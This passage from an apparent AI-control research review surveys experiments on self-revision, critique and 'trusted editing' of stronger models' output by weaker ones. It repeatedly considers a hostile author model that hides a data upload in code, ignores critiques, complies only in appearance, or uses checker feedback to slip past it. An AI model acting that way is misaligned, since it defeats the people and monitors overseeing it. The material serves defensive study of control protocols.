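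All four models started at about the same level, so their first drafts are a poor guide to how well they revise. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this by giving different models the same drafts. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 84.6% of the tasks when revising Qwen3 14B's drafts, while Qwen3 14B succeeded on 15.8% when revising them itself.

Larger models were not reliably better either. Qwen3 32B scored only 30% on exact length, well below the much smaller Llama. Some models barely responded to the feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero when it was asked for anything from ten fewer words to twenty more.

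Accuracy could not fall in this experiment because the loop never asked a model to revise a draft that already met the rules, so the break rate in the accuracy formula was zero. A perfect checker both identifies errors for the model and protects correct drafts from further editing. A trusted editor that acts on a false alarm can still break a correct output.

In the exact-length tasks, 85% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly, and runs that had already repeated a draft were much less likely to succeed later. To test whether old drafts in the prompt caused the repetition, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and its feedback. The share of runs that produced a new draft at the next step rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points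 for GLM, to 8%.

More rounds did not help much. The researchers continued 144 selected failures to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded.

Counting words is a narrow skill, and these results may not carry over to repairing programs. They do show that a model given an accurate report of a fault may still fail to fix it, even when the fault is simple. A trusted model should therefore be tested as an editor before anyone relies on it, because neither its size nor the quality of its own first drafts reliably predicts how well it will edit.

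### Agents that test their own programs

Coding agents can produce some of their own feedback by running commands. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how good this feedback is for ten command-line agents. Language-model judges marked where in each run the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it, so that they could compare the agent's own check with the test results.

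| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| **Did the agent check its first complete solution?** | Yes in 99.5% of cases |
| **If the solution was wrong, did the check reveal an error?** | Yes in 61.4% |
| **If the check revealed an error, was the solution really wrong?** | Yes in 92.7% |
| **If the check revealed no error, was the solution right?** | Yes in 51.5% |
| **If the check correctly revealed an error, did the agent repair it?** | Yes in 49.4% |

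The agents found and repaired roughly 30% of their wrong solutions (61.4% of 49.4%). When a check found an error, that was good evidence that the solution was wrong, but a solution that passed was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This is partly because the rates together imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right, so missing even a moderate share of the errors let through nearly as many wrong solutions as right ones.

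Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run, far more than in the experiments without feedback. The agents saw what their programs did, and they had many errors to repair because their starting accuracy was low. Some of the gain may also come from work the agents would have done anyway, because the judges marked the earliest complete solution and an agent might not have finished improving it.

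Across the ten agents, those that repaired more of the errors they found had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. This is not very surprising, since each successful repair directly raises final accuracy.

Luo and colleagues then trained smaller models to check and repair their solutions better. In the training examples, a smaller model wrote the first solution and a stronger model demonstrated how to test and fix it. This training raised Pass@1 by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points over the untrained models, and by 4.5 to 8.6 points over training on the stronger model's complete runs. A likely reason is that the complete runs contain the stronger model's mistakes rather than the ones the smaller model needs to learn to repair.

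The same problem could affect a trusted editor, which has to repair a stronger model's mistakes. If it has practised only on its own mistakes or those of similar models, it may be poorly prepared for this.

### Refining an answer or sampling again

Revision uses extra model calls that could instead be used for new attempts. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on five sets of mathematics problems, using four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods started with eight independent answers. One method took the most common answer. The other did so only after putting each answer through four rounds in which the model continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it.

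On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, refinement beat the plain vote for all four models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.0% with the plain vote and 81.6% after refinement, while Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% to 58.0%. But on a set of very hard problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 10.0% to 6.7%, a difference of one problem.

Bilal and colleagues argue that additional samples mostly repeat the same few approaches. On one set of hard problems, they found an average of about 1.2 distinct approaches among two samples and only about 2.5 among 32. If most of the samples share a mistake, voting over more of them will give the same wrong answer, whereas a revision might correct it.

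The main comparison gave both methods the same number of starting answers, but refinement used far more computation. Each refined answer took 13 calls, one for the first attempt and three for each of the four rounds. Refining eight answers therefore took 104 calls, while the plain vote took eight. The result shows that a lot of additional revision can help, but it is weaker evidence that revision is the best use of those calls.

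Most of the gain also came from the repeated rewriting rather than the critiques. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH500 with the critique step and 55.6% without it. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that their models improved more when they solved the task again than when they criticised an answer. An editor that rewrote the answer or solved the task again would leave less of the author's work intact.

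### The value of one message from outside

Current coding agents still benefit from being told they have failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 programming requests. Each request started a new conversation but built on the code from the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, and the agents did not see the results.

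The agents completed 66% to 84% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every test. Agents submitted work that passed their own tests, and the next request built on any mistakes those tests had missed.

In a second version, an agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. This raised the average share of completed chains to 59%, with gains from 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the benefit came from the information and not just from another attempt. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of telling the agent only that it had failed.

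The repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke at some point.

Cuadron and Gupta also deliberately rejected some correct work to test the effect of false alarms. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra left the code passing its tests in about 98% of these cases, which implies a break rate of about 2%, compared with about 14% for GPT-4.1 on science questions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a coding agent can run the program to check that it works, while a model answering a science question has little besides its own reasoning to confirm a correct answer.

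This is encouraging for trusted editing, where false alarms may be common. However, these agents are among the strongest available and were returning to their own code. A weaker editor may be less able to recognize correct code that it could not have written itself.

Self-revision is most likely to help when a capable model receives outside feedback about something that can be checked. Meeting only some of these conditions is often not enough. Qwen3 14B failed most of the exact-length tasks even with perfect feedback, and strong coding agents left many of their mistakes in place until someone told them that the work had failed. Style tasks are a partial exception, because they have no correct answer that a revision could make wrong, and judges may simply prefer a more polished version.

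### Authors that want a flaw to survive

In all these experiments, the model that revises its work has no known reason to keep its errors. Only one experiment planted faults on purpose, and it used a hidden program to do so rather than the model. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 mathematics problems and tools such as calculators. In each corrupted run, the program replaced one tool result with a plausible but false one.

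Without a review step, Haiku solved 72.4% of the corrupted problems and Sonnet 81.5%. Both models solved every problem when the system made them reconsider before submitting a final answer. When a separate check was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, mainly because the models often skipped it.

The study is a small pilot with 31 problems, most of them easy enough to solve without the tool. The fault also appeared only once per run, so a model that repeated the calculation got the correct result, which happened in 11 of the 55 runs with required review. Still, the study suggests that making a model look again can expose a fault it would otherwise accept.

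The model in that study had good reason to reject the false result. A model that had deliberately added the upload to the sensor function would learn nothing new from reviewing the code, and it could write a critique that corrected the slice without mentioning the upload. Luo and colleagues measured a 61% detection rate for errors that agents tried to find, so that rate cannot predict how often a model would disclose something it meant to hide.

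Outside feedback makes a revised output safer only if it covers the unwanted content. Tests of the average that a program returns do not cover that content, so revision based on them could improve the program without making it safer.

Detailed feedback could also help a hostile author. GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length rules in 5% of its first drafts and in nearly all cases after eight rounds of feedback. A hostile author with the same skill might use a checker's reports to find a version of the upload that the checker does not flag. This is an inference, since Jiang and colleagues studied only cooperative revision. Trusted editing avoids the risk if the edited output never goes back to the author, but any repair then depends on the skill of a weaker model.

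## Experiments in which another model reviews or rewrites

A second model can critique the author model's output and leave the revision to the author, or it can write the final text itself, as in trusted editing. Although the author writes the final text in critique experiments, they are still relevant to trusted editing because they measure how well one model finds another's mistakes.

In the sensor function, a critic could point out both the wrong slice and the upload. A cooperative author would correct both, but an uncooperative author could correct only the slice and keep the upload. If an editor writes the final text instead, the author can't choose which corrections to make, but the editor has to work out the right slice itself.

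| | Critique and revision | Direct rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the final text** | The author | The second model |
| **What the second model must be able to do** | Describe a fault | Write a replacement |
| **Effect of a false alarm** | The author can ignore it | The second model may change correct text |
| **How an unwilling author can keep its addition** | Ignore the critique, or comply only in appearance | Hide the addition well enough in the first version |

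In trusted editing, the author is more capable than the editor, so the final text would be more skillful if the editor only critiqued it and the author made the revisions. Having the editor rewrite the text directly loses some of that skill but gives the editor control over the result.

### Critics that look for bugs

CriticGPT is a 2024 model from the GPT-4 family, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current critics perform. The tests by McAleese and colleagues are still useful because they covered both *inserted* bugs, which contractors had planted, and *detected* bugs, which ChatGPT had written by accident and a person had already caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

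Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. For inserted bugs, they preferred a model's critique to a person's more than 80% of the time. For detected bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of comparisons. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues say the human critiques lost mainly because they contained fewer comments.

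Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance with a program that sampled 28 candidate critiques and added a bonus to a critique's score for each passage it commented on. With a larger bonus, the critiques reported more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who deleted or changed some of the model's comments reached a better balance than the model did at any setting.

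A model that invents a bug while rewriting code directly will change working code, whereas an invented bug in a critique wastes the reader's time. In one comment, CriticGPT flagged the file-access function for opening files only for reading, on the grounds that this ignored other possible uses. An editor acting on this comment might have let the program write to files it only needed to read, making the program less secure.

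In another experiment, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The critic therefore found faults that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating. This suggests that an editor that acted on every report would often change answers that needed little or no change.

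In the same project, researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the inserted bugs were not trivially easy to spot. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, which is a warning about using weak models as editors. Contractors had tried to insert bugs that an existing critic would sometimes miss, and an author model that hid its additions would pose a similar problem. Yet in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A trusted model might therefore do better if asked to describe what is wrong with a program rather than only to judge whether it looks suspicious.

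None of these tests measured whether code improved after a critique. The test that came closest to measuring correctness used hard competition problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was lopsided, because they had sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution. So people's preference for a critique is weak evidence that it would lead to a correct repair.

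### One author, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked how each critique affected the final answer. The author model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Three models then reviewed all 100 solutions: Gemini itself, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer either accepted a solution or rejected it with a critique, and after each rejection the author model revised the solution once. Every answer was a number, so a program could mark it.

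| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 52% | – | – | – | – |
| **Gemini itself** | 58% | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 64% | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 52% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain with gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but the gain from self-review (p = 0.15) and the difference between these two reviewers (p = 0.24) could be. The reviewers differed most clearly in false rejections, with Gemini rejecting 35% of its own correct answers and gpt-oss-20b rejecting 2%.

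In one false rejection, the author had correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer cited an irrelevant fact about triangles and wrote that the number had to be smaller, and the author changed its answer to 7. Llama typically failed by restating the author's reasoning in polished language and declaring it correct. Its reviews doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) without changing any answers.

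The two rates in the accuracy formula are repairs divided by the 48 wrong answers and breakages divided by the 52 correct answers. The last column applies these rates to a more accurate author.

| Reviewer | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even point | Result for an author at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini itself** | 19% | 6% | 76% | 86.7% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 25% | 0% | 100% | 92.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0% | 0% | None | 90.0% |

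The zero break rate for gpt-oss-20b could be due to chance, since a reviewer with a true break rate of 5% would still break none of 52 correct answers about 7% of the time. At a 5% break rate, the break-even point would be an author accuracy of 83%, and the author with 90% accuracy would fall to 88%. The fix rates may also be too high for a stronger author, whose remaining errors tend to be harder to spot.

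### The author as a filter

The author model changed only three of the 18 correct answers that self-review rejected. Tanveer calls this "revision inertia" and warns that it can make a poor reviewer look safe. Each problem has one right number, so changing all 18 answers would have made them wrong and left final accuracy at 43%, below the 52% the model reached with no review.

"Inertia" may not be the best word, because the author model was selective. When self-review rejected its answers, it changed 32 of the 41 wrong ones (78%) but only 17% of the correct ones. It apparently had some information about which answers were right and used it to filter the critiques.

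Direct rewriting removes this filter. If a trusted editor wrongly suspects a line of code, it can change the line without a stronger model checking the suspicion first, so break rates from critique experiments may underestimate those in trusted editing. But the filter would also let an untrusted author keep unwanted content, and an author that ignored only the comment about the upload would still have a good record of accepting critiques.

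Tanveer describes the study as a controlled pilot. It has one author, one type of problem and one round of revision. Each level of reviewer ability has only one model, and each model comes from a different family, so ability and family may both have contributed to the results. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A provider's usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and these counted as acceptances, which would understate its ability to detect errors. Llama's behaviour also depended on the length of the prompt, and it returned mostly empty text with the original, longer one.

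A developer could send the critique to a third model so that the model that wrote the answer doesn't make the final decision. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer code and logic problems and a second copy criticise the answers. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The critic improved the weaker model's judgements in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct answers as it did without the critic.

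In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less on its own when given a critique. This setup could help a trusted model decide which outputs to edit. However, a critic as capable as the model that wrote the output would often also be untrusted, so the weaker trusted model would have to verify the critic's claims.

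### Critics weaker than the author

Tanveer's weakest reviewer was useless, but a critic can be stronger than that reviewer and still weaker than the model it criticises. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that criticism demands less of a model than solving or judging a task. A critic that only suggests checking a missing condition could help a stronger model use what it already knows. They had a small model criticise a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revised.

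| Test | Author | Critic | First answer | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond (graduate science)** | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| **IFEval (following instructions)** | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| **AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics)** | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on GPQA is about three of 198 questions, and the gain on AIME is two of 60. Only the IFEval gain is large. IFEval measures whether text obeys rules that a program can check, such as a length limit. A model can often detect that it broke such a rule when it rereads its answer.

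This raises the question of how much the critique itself contributed. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, but they did vary the critique's quality. They took one critique from a group of attempts at the same question and used it to revise every attempt in the group. The "best" critique had previously turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and the "worst" had done the reverse, wherever such cases existed. The table gives the share of tasks for which at least one of four answers was correct:

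| | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| **No critique or revision** | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| **Each answer's own critique** | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| **Best critique, shared** | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| **Random critique, shared** | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| **Worst critique, shared** | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On GPQA, the author model solved fewer questions after revising with the worst critiques than it did without revising. On IFEval, scores rose by more than nine points even with the worst critiques, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the second attempt. The GPQA loss may overstate the harm, because giving four answers the same critique could make them more alike and so reduce the chance that one of them is right.

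For trusted editing, these results support the idea that a weaker model can contribute to a stronger model's work, especially where the faults are visible. They don't show that the weaker model could make the repairs itself. On AIME, the critic alone solved 40% of the problems, and the much more accurate author model wrote every final answer.

### Training the author on its critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model so that it would keep the benefit of critiques without needing a critic. They used a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). Here the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the critique.

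1. **Answers.** The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. **Critiques.** The weak model criticises each answer.
3. **Filter.** The strong model revises each answer with the help of its critique. A critique stays in the training set only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
4. **Training.** The teacher and the student both process the original answer and predict each next token. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
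5. **Repetition.** The updated model writes new answers, with new mistakes, and the weak model criticises those.

With x for the question, y for the original answer, f for the critique and P for the model's predicted probabilities, the training minimises

```
loss = average over kept examples of
       sum over positions t of
       KL( P(next token | x, y before t)  ||  P(next token | x, f, y before t) )
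```

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the student assigns the same probabilities as the teacher.

On IFEval, average accuracy without a critic rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, and most of that gain remained at the end of training. On a held-out set of 121 science questions, the same measure rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The peak may overstate the gain, because the best pass was chosen using the same questions that measure success.

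The filter also limits the claim that weak supervision is enough, because the method needs an answer key or a checking program to decide whether a revised answer is correct. Neither would be available for many of the tasks that motivate the paper, where the supervisor cannot judge the result.

The method still shows that oversight work can directly raise capability. The critic starts as a weak supervisor, and its comments become training material that improves the stronger model even when nobody supervises it. The critic's ability stays the same, so the gap between the two models grows. The same could happen with trusted editing if developers trained the author on its edited outputs, because the editor's repairs of ordinary errors would also improve later versions of the author.

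### Aligner: a small model that writes the final answer

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the design closest to trusted editing. A small model reads a question and a larger model's answer, then writes the version that the user receives. The small model needs no access to the larger model's internals, so once trained, it can edit answers from many models.

The training set began with 27,000 questions, which several open models answered. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving unchanged any that already met the guidelines. The final set contained about 50,000 examples. The editor learned to predict the corrected answer from the question and the original answer, and came in versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

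Before training on corrections, the editor trained on copying answers unchanged, which improved the final results. Learning to copy should also keep the break rate down, since the model Yang and colleagues trained only on wrong answers learned to reverse correct ones too.

GPT-4 and human annotators compared the original and edited answers, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The score for each was

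score = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

The score is the percentage of comparisons the edited answers win minus the percentage they lose, so 55 wins, 30 losses and 15 draws in 100 comparisons give +25%. It doesn't measure how much more helpful the edited answers are or how many more of them are correct. GPT-4 was instructed to call two answers equal only sparingly, so a slight difference could count as a full win.

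Averaged over 11 author models, the 7-billion-parameter editor scored +23.8% for harmlessness. Its helpfulness score was +68.9% on empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries, but +21.9% on the two sets of safety-related questions. The +21.9% is more comparable with the harmlessness score because both come from the same questions.

On these safety questions, the editor was tested on answers from 11 models to two sets of questions. Harmlessness improved in all 22 combinations of model and question set, and helpfulness improved in 19. In the other three, the edited answers were less helpful. For example, Llama2-70B-Chat's answers gained 4.1% on harmlessness and lost 6.6% on helpfulness on one set. These results are totals over hundreds of answers, so they don't show how often a single edit improved both.

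Ji and colleagues also compared their editor with self-critique by the author. Each cell gives the helpfulness score first and the harmlessness score second:

| Author | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | +26.6% / +15.3% | +17.5% / +26.9% |
| **Alpaca2-7B** | +30.1% / +14.4% | +36.6% / +58.9% |
| **Beaver-7B** | +12.8% / −11.6% | +15.4% / +9.0% |
| **Llama2-13B-Chat** | +15.0% / +11.1% | +17.8% / +19.5% |

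The outside editor did better than self-critique on harmlessness for all four author models. On helpfulness, it lost only for GPT-4, the strongest author. This would be expected if a strong author is better at making its own answers useful, while a small editor with the right training is better at removing harmful material. The comparison favours the editor, though, because it was trained for the task while the authors were only prompted.

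### Preference gains and correct answers

An edit can raise a preference score without correcting an error. One user said her daughter had watched videos on her tablet after being told not to. Alpaca-7B advised her in one sentence to take the tablet away. The editor's version acknowledged her anger and suggested a conversation and a way for the daughter to earn the tablet back. Many judges would prefer the edited version, but the original contained no error that a test could detect.

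Length may also have influenced the judges. The editor increased the average length of GPT-4's answers from about 80 to 128 and that of Claude 2's from about 26 to 90. But it shortened the Llama 2 models' answers, so longer text cannot explain all the gains. GPT-4 had also helped to write the training corrections before serving as a judge, so it may have favoured a style it had taught. Blind human ratings for four of the answering models came close to GPT-4's scores, which reduces this concern, but a preferred answer may still be incorrect.

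Editing improved a strong model's results much less on tests with right and wrong answers. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the smallest editor reportedly improved GPT-4's score by 0.75% and the 7-billion-parameter editor improved it by 1.89%, or roughly one to three of the 164 problems. Both editors improved GPT-4's score on competition mathematics by about 0.1%, and the larger one lowered its score on a test of common misconceptions by 1.2%. The larger editor raised Llama2-7B-Chat's mathematics score by 12.8%, so it could improve correctness when the original model was weak.

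Ji and colleagues suggest that the editor often copies an answer when the task is unfamiliar, which would explain why it did little damage to GPT-4's code. But they report only the net change, and a small net gain could mean either that the editor changed very little or that its fixes and new errors nearly cancelled out. The programs also had no unwanted content for the editor to find. A trusted editor would have to copy most of a strong author's code and still recognise the few lines that do not belong, and this experiment measured only the copying.

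Ji and colleagues also used the edits to train the models that had written the original answers, much as Jin and colleagues later did with critiques. After Alpaca-7B learned to imitate the edited answers, it scored +14.0% for helpfulness and +63.7% for harmlessness. Training it instead to prefer the edited answers over the originals improved its harmlessness by a similar amount, but its helpfulness score fell to −38.9% with one method and −51.3% with another. The researchers attribute the losses to cautious answers with less information.

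### Editing one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same group, has the author model write one sentence at a time. The editor copies or rewrites each sentence, and the author continues from the edited text. An early correction can thus change the reasoning that follows, while the method still draws on the author's greater skill.

Editing by a second model improved correctness. With Llama3-70B-Instruct as the author, an 8-billion-parameter editor raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 3.5 percentage points. An editor as large as the author did barely better with the same number of corrections. For the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, editors of 2 and 8 billion parameters added 6.1 and 11.3 points. In another comparison, a 2-billion-parameter sentence editor matched a 70-billion-parameter Aligner that rewrote finished answers.

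These are the most encouraging results here for weak editors, but the problems came from the three easiest of the collection's difficulty levels, and the editors had trained on 3,504 problems from the same collection, with corrections by larger models such as GPT-4. They had also trained specifically to correct mathematics, which an editor trained only to remove suspicious material would not have practiced.

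On conversational questions the two aims diverged as the number of corrected sentences grew. The table gives scores for a 2-billion-parameter editor working with Llama2-70B-Chat, again as wins minus losses against the author alone:

| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| **5** | +62.7% | −13.0% |
| **7** | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| **10** | +9.9% | +22.2% |

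Helpfulness peaked after three rounds of correction and harmlessness after seven. Lou and colleagues say that further corrections made the answers too wordy and therefore less helpful, and they acknowledge that the evaluation was unstable. The exact peaks may not be reliable, but an operator who kept editing to make the answers safer would have lost much of the gain in helpfulness.

Sentence-by-sentence editing would also weaken control over a hostile author. The author sees each edit before it writes the next sentence, so if the editor deleted the upload, the author could put it back in another form a few lines later. The editor has to judge each line before it has seen the rest of the program, and a line that packages the readings may look harmless until a later line sends the package away. An editor that waits for the finished program can see both lines.

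## Experiments on making code safer: what happens to its function

Any trusted editor would have to remove something harmful from a program and keep the program working. The closest measurements of this problem come from research on secure code generation, where the harmful part is a vulnerability, an accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit. Vulnerabilities are often harder to remove than the upload in the sensor function, because an editor can delete the upload without losing anything the program needs, but a program that opens a file unsafely still has to open the file.

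### Four techniques, scored on the same programs

Dai and colleagues tested four published techniques for making generated code safer, and measured security and function on the same programs.

| Technique | When it acts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| **SVEN and SafeCoder** | Training | Train the model further on code with and without vulnerabilities |
| **CodeGuard+** | Generation | Favours tokens that lead to secure code, and adds security advice to the prompt |
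| **PromSec** | Repeated generation | Scans the program and generates it again until the scanner finds nothing |

PromSec is the only revision loop among them. When its scanner finds a vulnerability, a separate neural network alters the code to make it safer. The author model then turns the altered code into a new prompt and writes another program from that prompt.

These techniques only partly resemble trusted editing. SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+ act before or while the model writes, and PromSec returns a newly generated program instead of an edited one. If a task worked before and fails afterwards, part of the reason may be that the model made two separate attempts at it. Comparing the results before and after doesn't separate this effect from the technique's own.

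The first of the two benchmarks, BigCodeBench, has 1,140 Python tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. The second, SecCodePLT, has 1,201 Python tasks chosen for their security risks but came without unit tests. To add them, Dai and colleagues had a model propose inputs, ran the reference solutions on them and used the outputs as the expected answers, which gave an average of 7.5 tests per task. They call this version SecCodePLT+.

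The experiments used five small open models as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. All seven are far behind the current frontier. Only PromSec could run on the two commercial models, because the other techniques need access to a model's weights or to the way it chooses tokens. A program counted as secure if none of three static analysers (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) reported a vulnerability.

### Why separate scores hid the conflict

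Earlier evaluations usually measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. Most of the security tasks had no unit tests, and the function tasks, such as those in HumanEval, were so simple that nearly every solution was secure. A technique could therefore score well on both by returning empty functions on the security tasks and working programs on the simple ones. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues also criticise this separation in *Position*, because it overlooks cases in which a security constraint stops the code from working.

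The simplest combined score is Secure-Pass@1, the share of tasks whose single program passes every test and has no reported vulnerability. Dai and colleagues consider it too strict, since a program with one small mistake can still save a developer time. Their own score, SAFE, gives partial credit. For one program per task it is the average over all tasks of

secure × (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)

where *secure* is 1 if the scanners find nothing and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of tests that the program passes. The exponential keeps the credit low for programs that pass few tests. Passing half of them earns 0.38 instead of 0.5.

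Suppose a model writes four programs, each with four tests:

| Program | Secure | Tests passed | Secure-Pass@1 | SAFE@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Works and is secure** | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Secure, with a small mistake** | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.65 |
| **Works but is vulnerable** | No | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Empty function** | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **All four** | 75% | 50% pass every test | 25% | 41% |

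Scored separately, 75% of this model's programs are secure and 50% are correct. From those figures alone, the share that are both secure and correct could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. If the figures came from different tasks, they would not limit that share at all.

### Fewer working programs, but no more secure ones

The BigCodeBench results for the two commercial models show the conflict:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With PromSec | GPT-4o | With PromSec |
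|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes every test (Pass@1)** | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| **No warning from CodeQL** | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| **No warning from Bearer** | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| **No warning from Bandit** | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| **Secure and correct (Secure-Pass@1)** | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| **SAFE@1** | 44.5% | 38.1% | 47.9% | 47.7% |

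With PromSec, GPT-4o's Pass@1 fell by 14 points, while the share of its programs that were both secure and correct fell by only 2. Most of the net loss was among programs that worked but had a vulnerability, whose share dropped from 22.7% to 10.6%. If PromSec had repaired the programs behind that 12-point drop, the share of secure and correct programs would have risen to almost 50%. It fell instead, so on balance the loop removed vulnerable programs by making them stop working.

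The CodeQL scores barely change in this table, so an evaluation that used CodeQL alone would have missed both the security gains and their limits. Dai and colleagues also checked a sample of programs by hand and reported results for 42 of them, half of which were vulnerable. CodeQL found 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, found 20 but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe programs, and another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged all 42. A trusted editor that relied on either model to choose which programs to edit would edit nearly all of them.

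The 2026 version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao) added significance tests. The drop under PromSec in BigCodeBench programs that were both secure and correct is unlikely to be due to chance for GPT-3.5, but could be for GPT-4o (p = 0.29). The GPT-4o results therefore support the claim that PromSec broke many working programs without a detectable gain in programs that were both secure and correct. PromSec did much more harm to two of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, more than halving their combined scores for security and correctness.

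On SecCodePLT+, only two of the 21 comparisons of secure and correct programs had p-values clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4o alone passed every test on 8.7% of these tasks, so there were few working programs to break. Most of the evidence for the conflict between security and function therefore comes from BigCodeBench.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) also found that much less code was both secure and working than a scanner's ratings suggested. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and working when judged by all the scanners and tests. SafeCoder dropped from 54.6% to 10.2%, and SVEN from 66.3% to 7.0%. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs did not work, and the scanners were especially likely to rate such code secure. These drops overstate the damage the techniques do, because they include tasks the models would have failed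 anyway.

### Deletion as a false repair

Dai and colleagues followed individual tasks to find out why function suffered. DeepSeek-Coder produced 146 programs on BigCodeBench that worked but were vulnerable (calculated from their counts and percentages). The table shows how many of these became "secure" but stopped working, and how often the vulnerable code had simply disappeared. The last column instead covers the programs that worked and were already secure.

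| Technique | Vulnerable programs that became secure but broken | Of these, vulnerable code removed | Secure working programs that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SVEN** | 69 (47%) | 75% | 59% |
| **SafeCoder** | 20 (14%) | 60% | 28% |
| **CodeGuard+** | 31 (21%) | 68% | 40% |
| **PromSec** | 63 (43%) | 92% | 70% |

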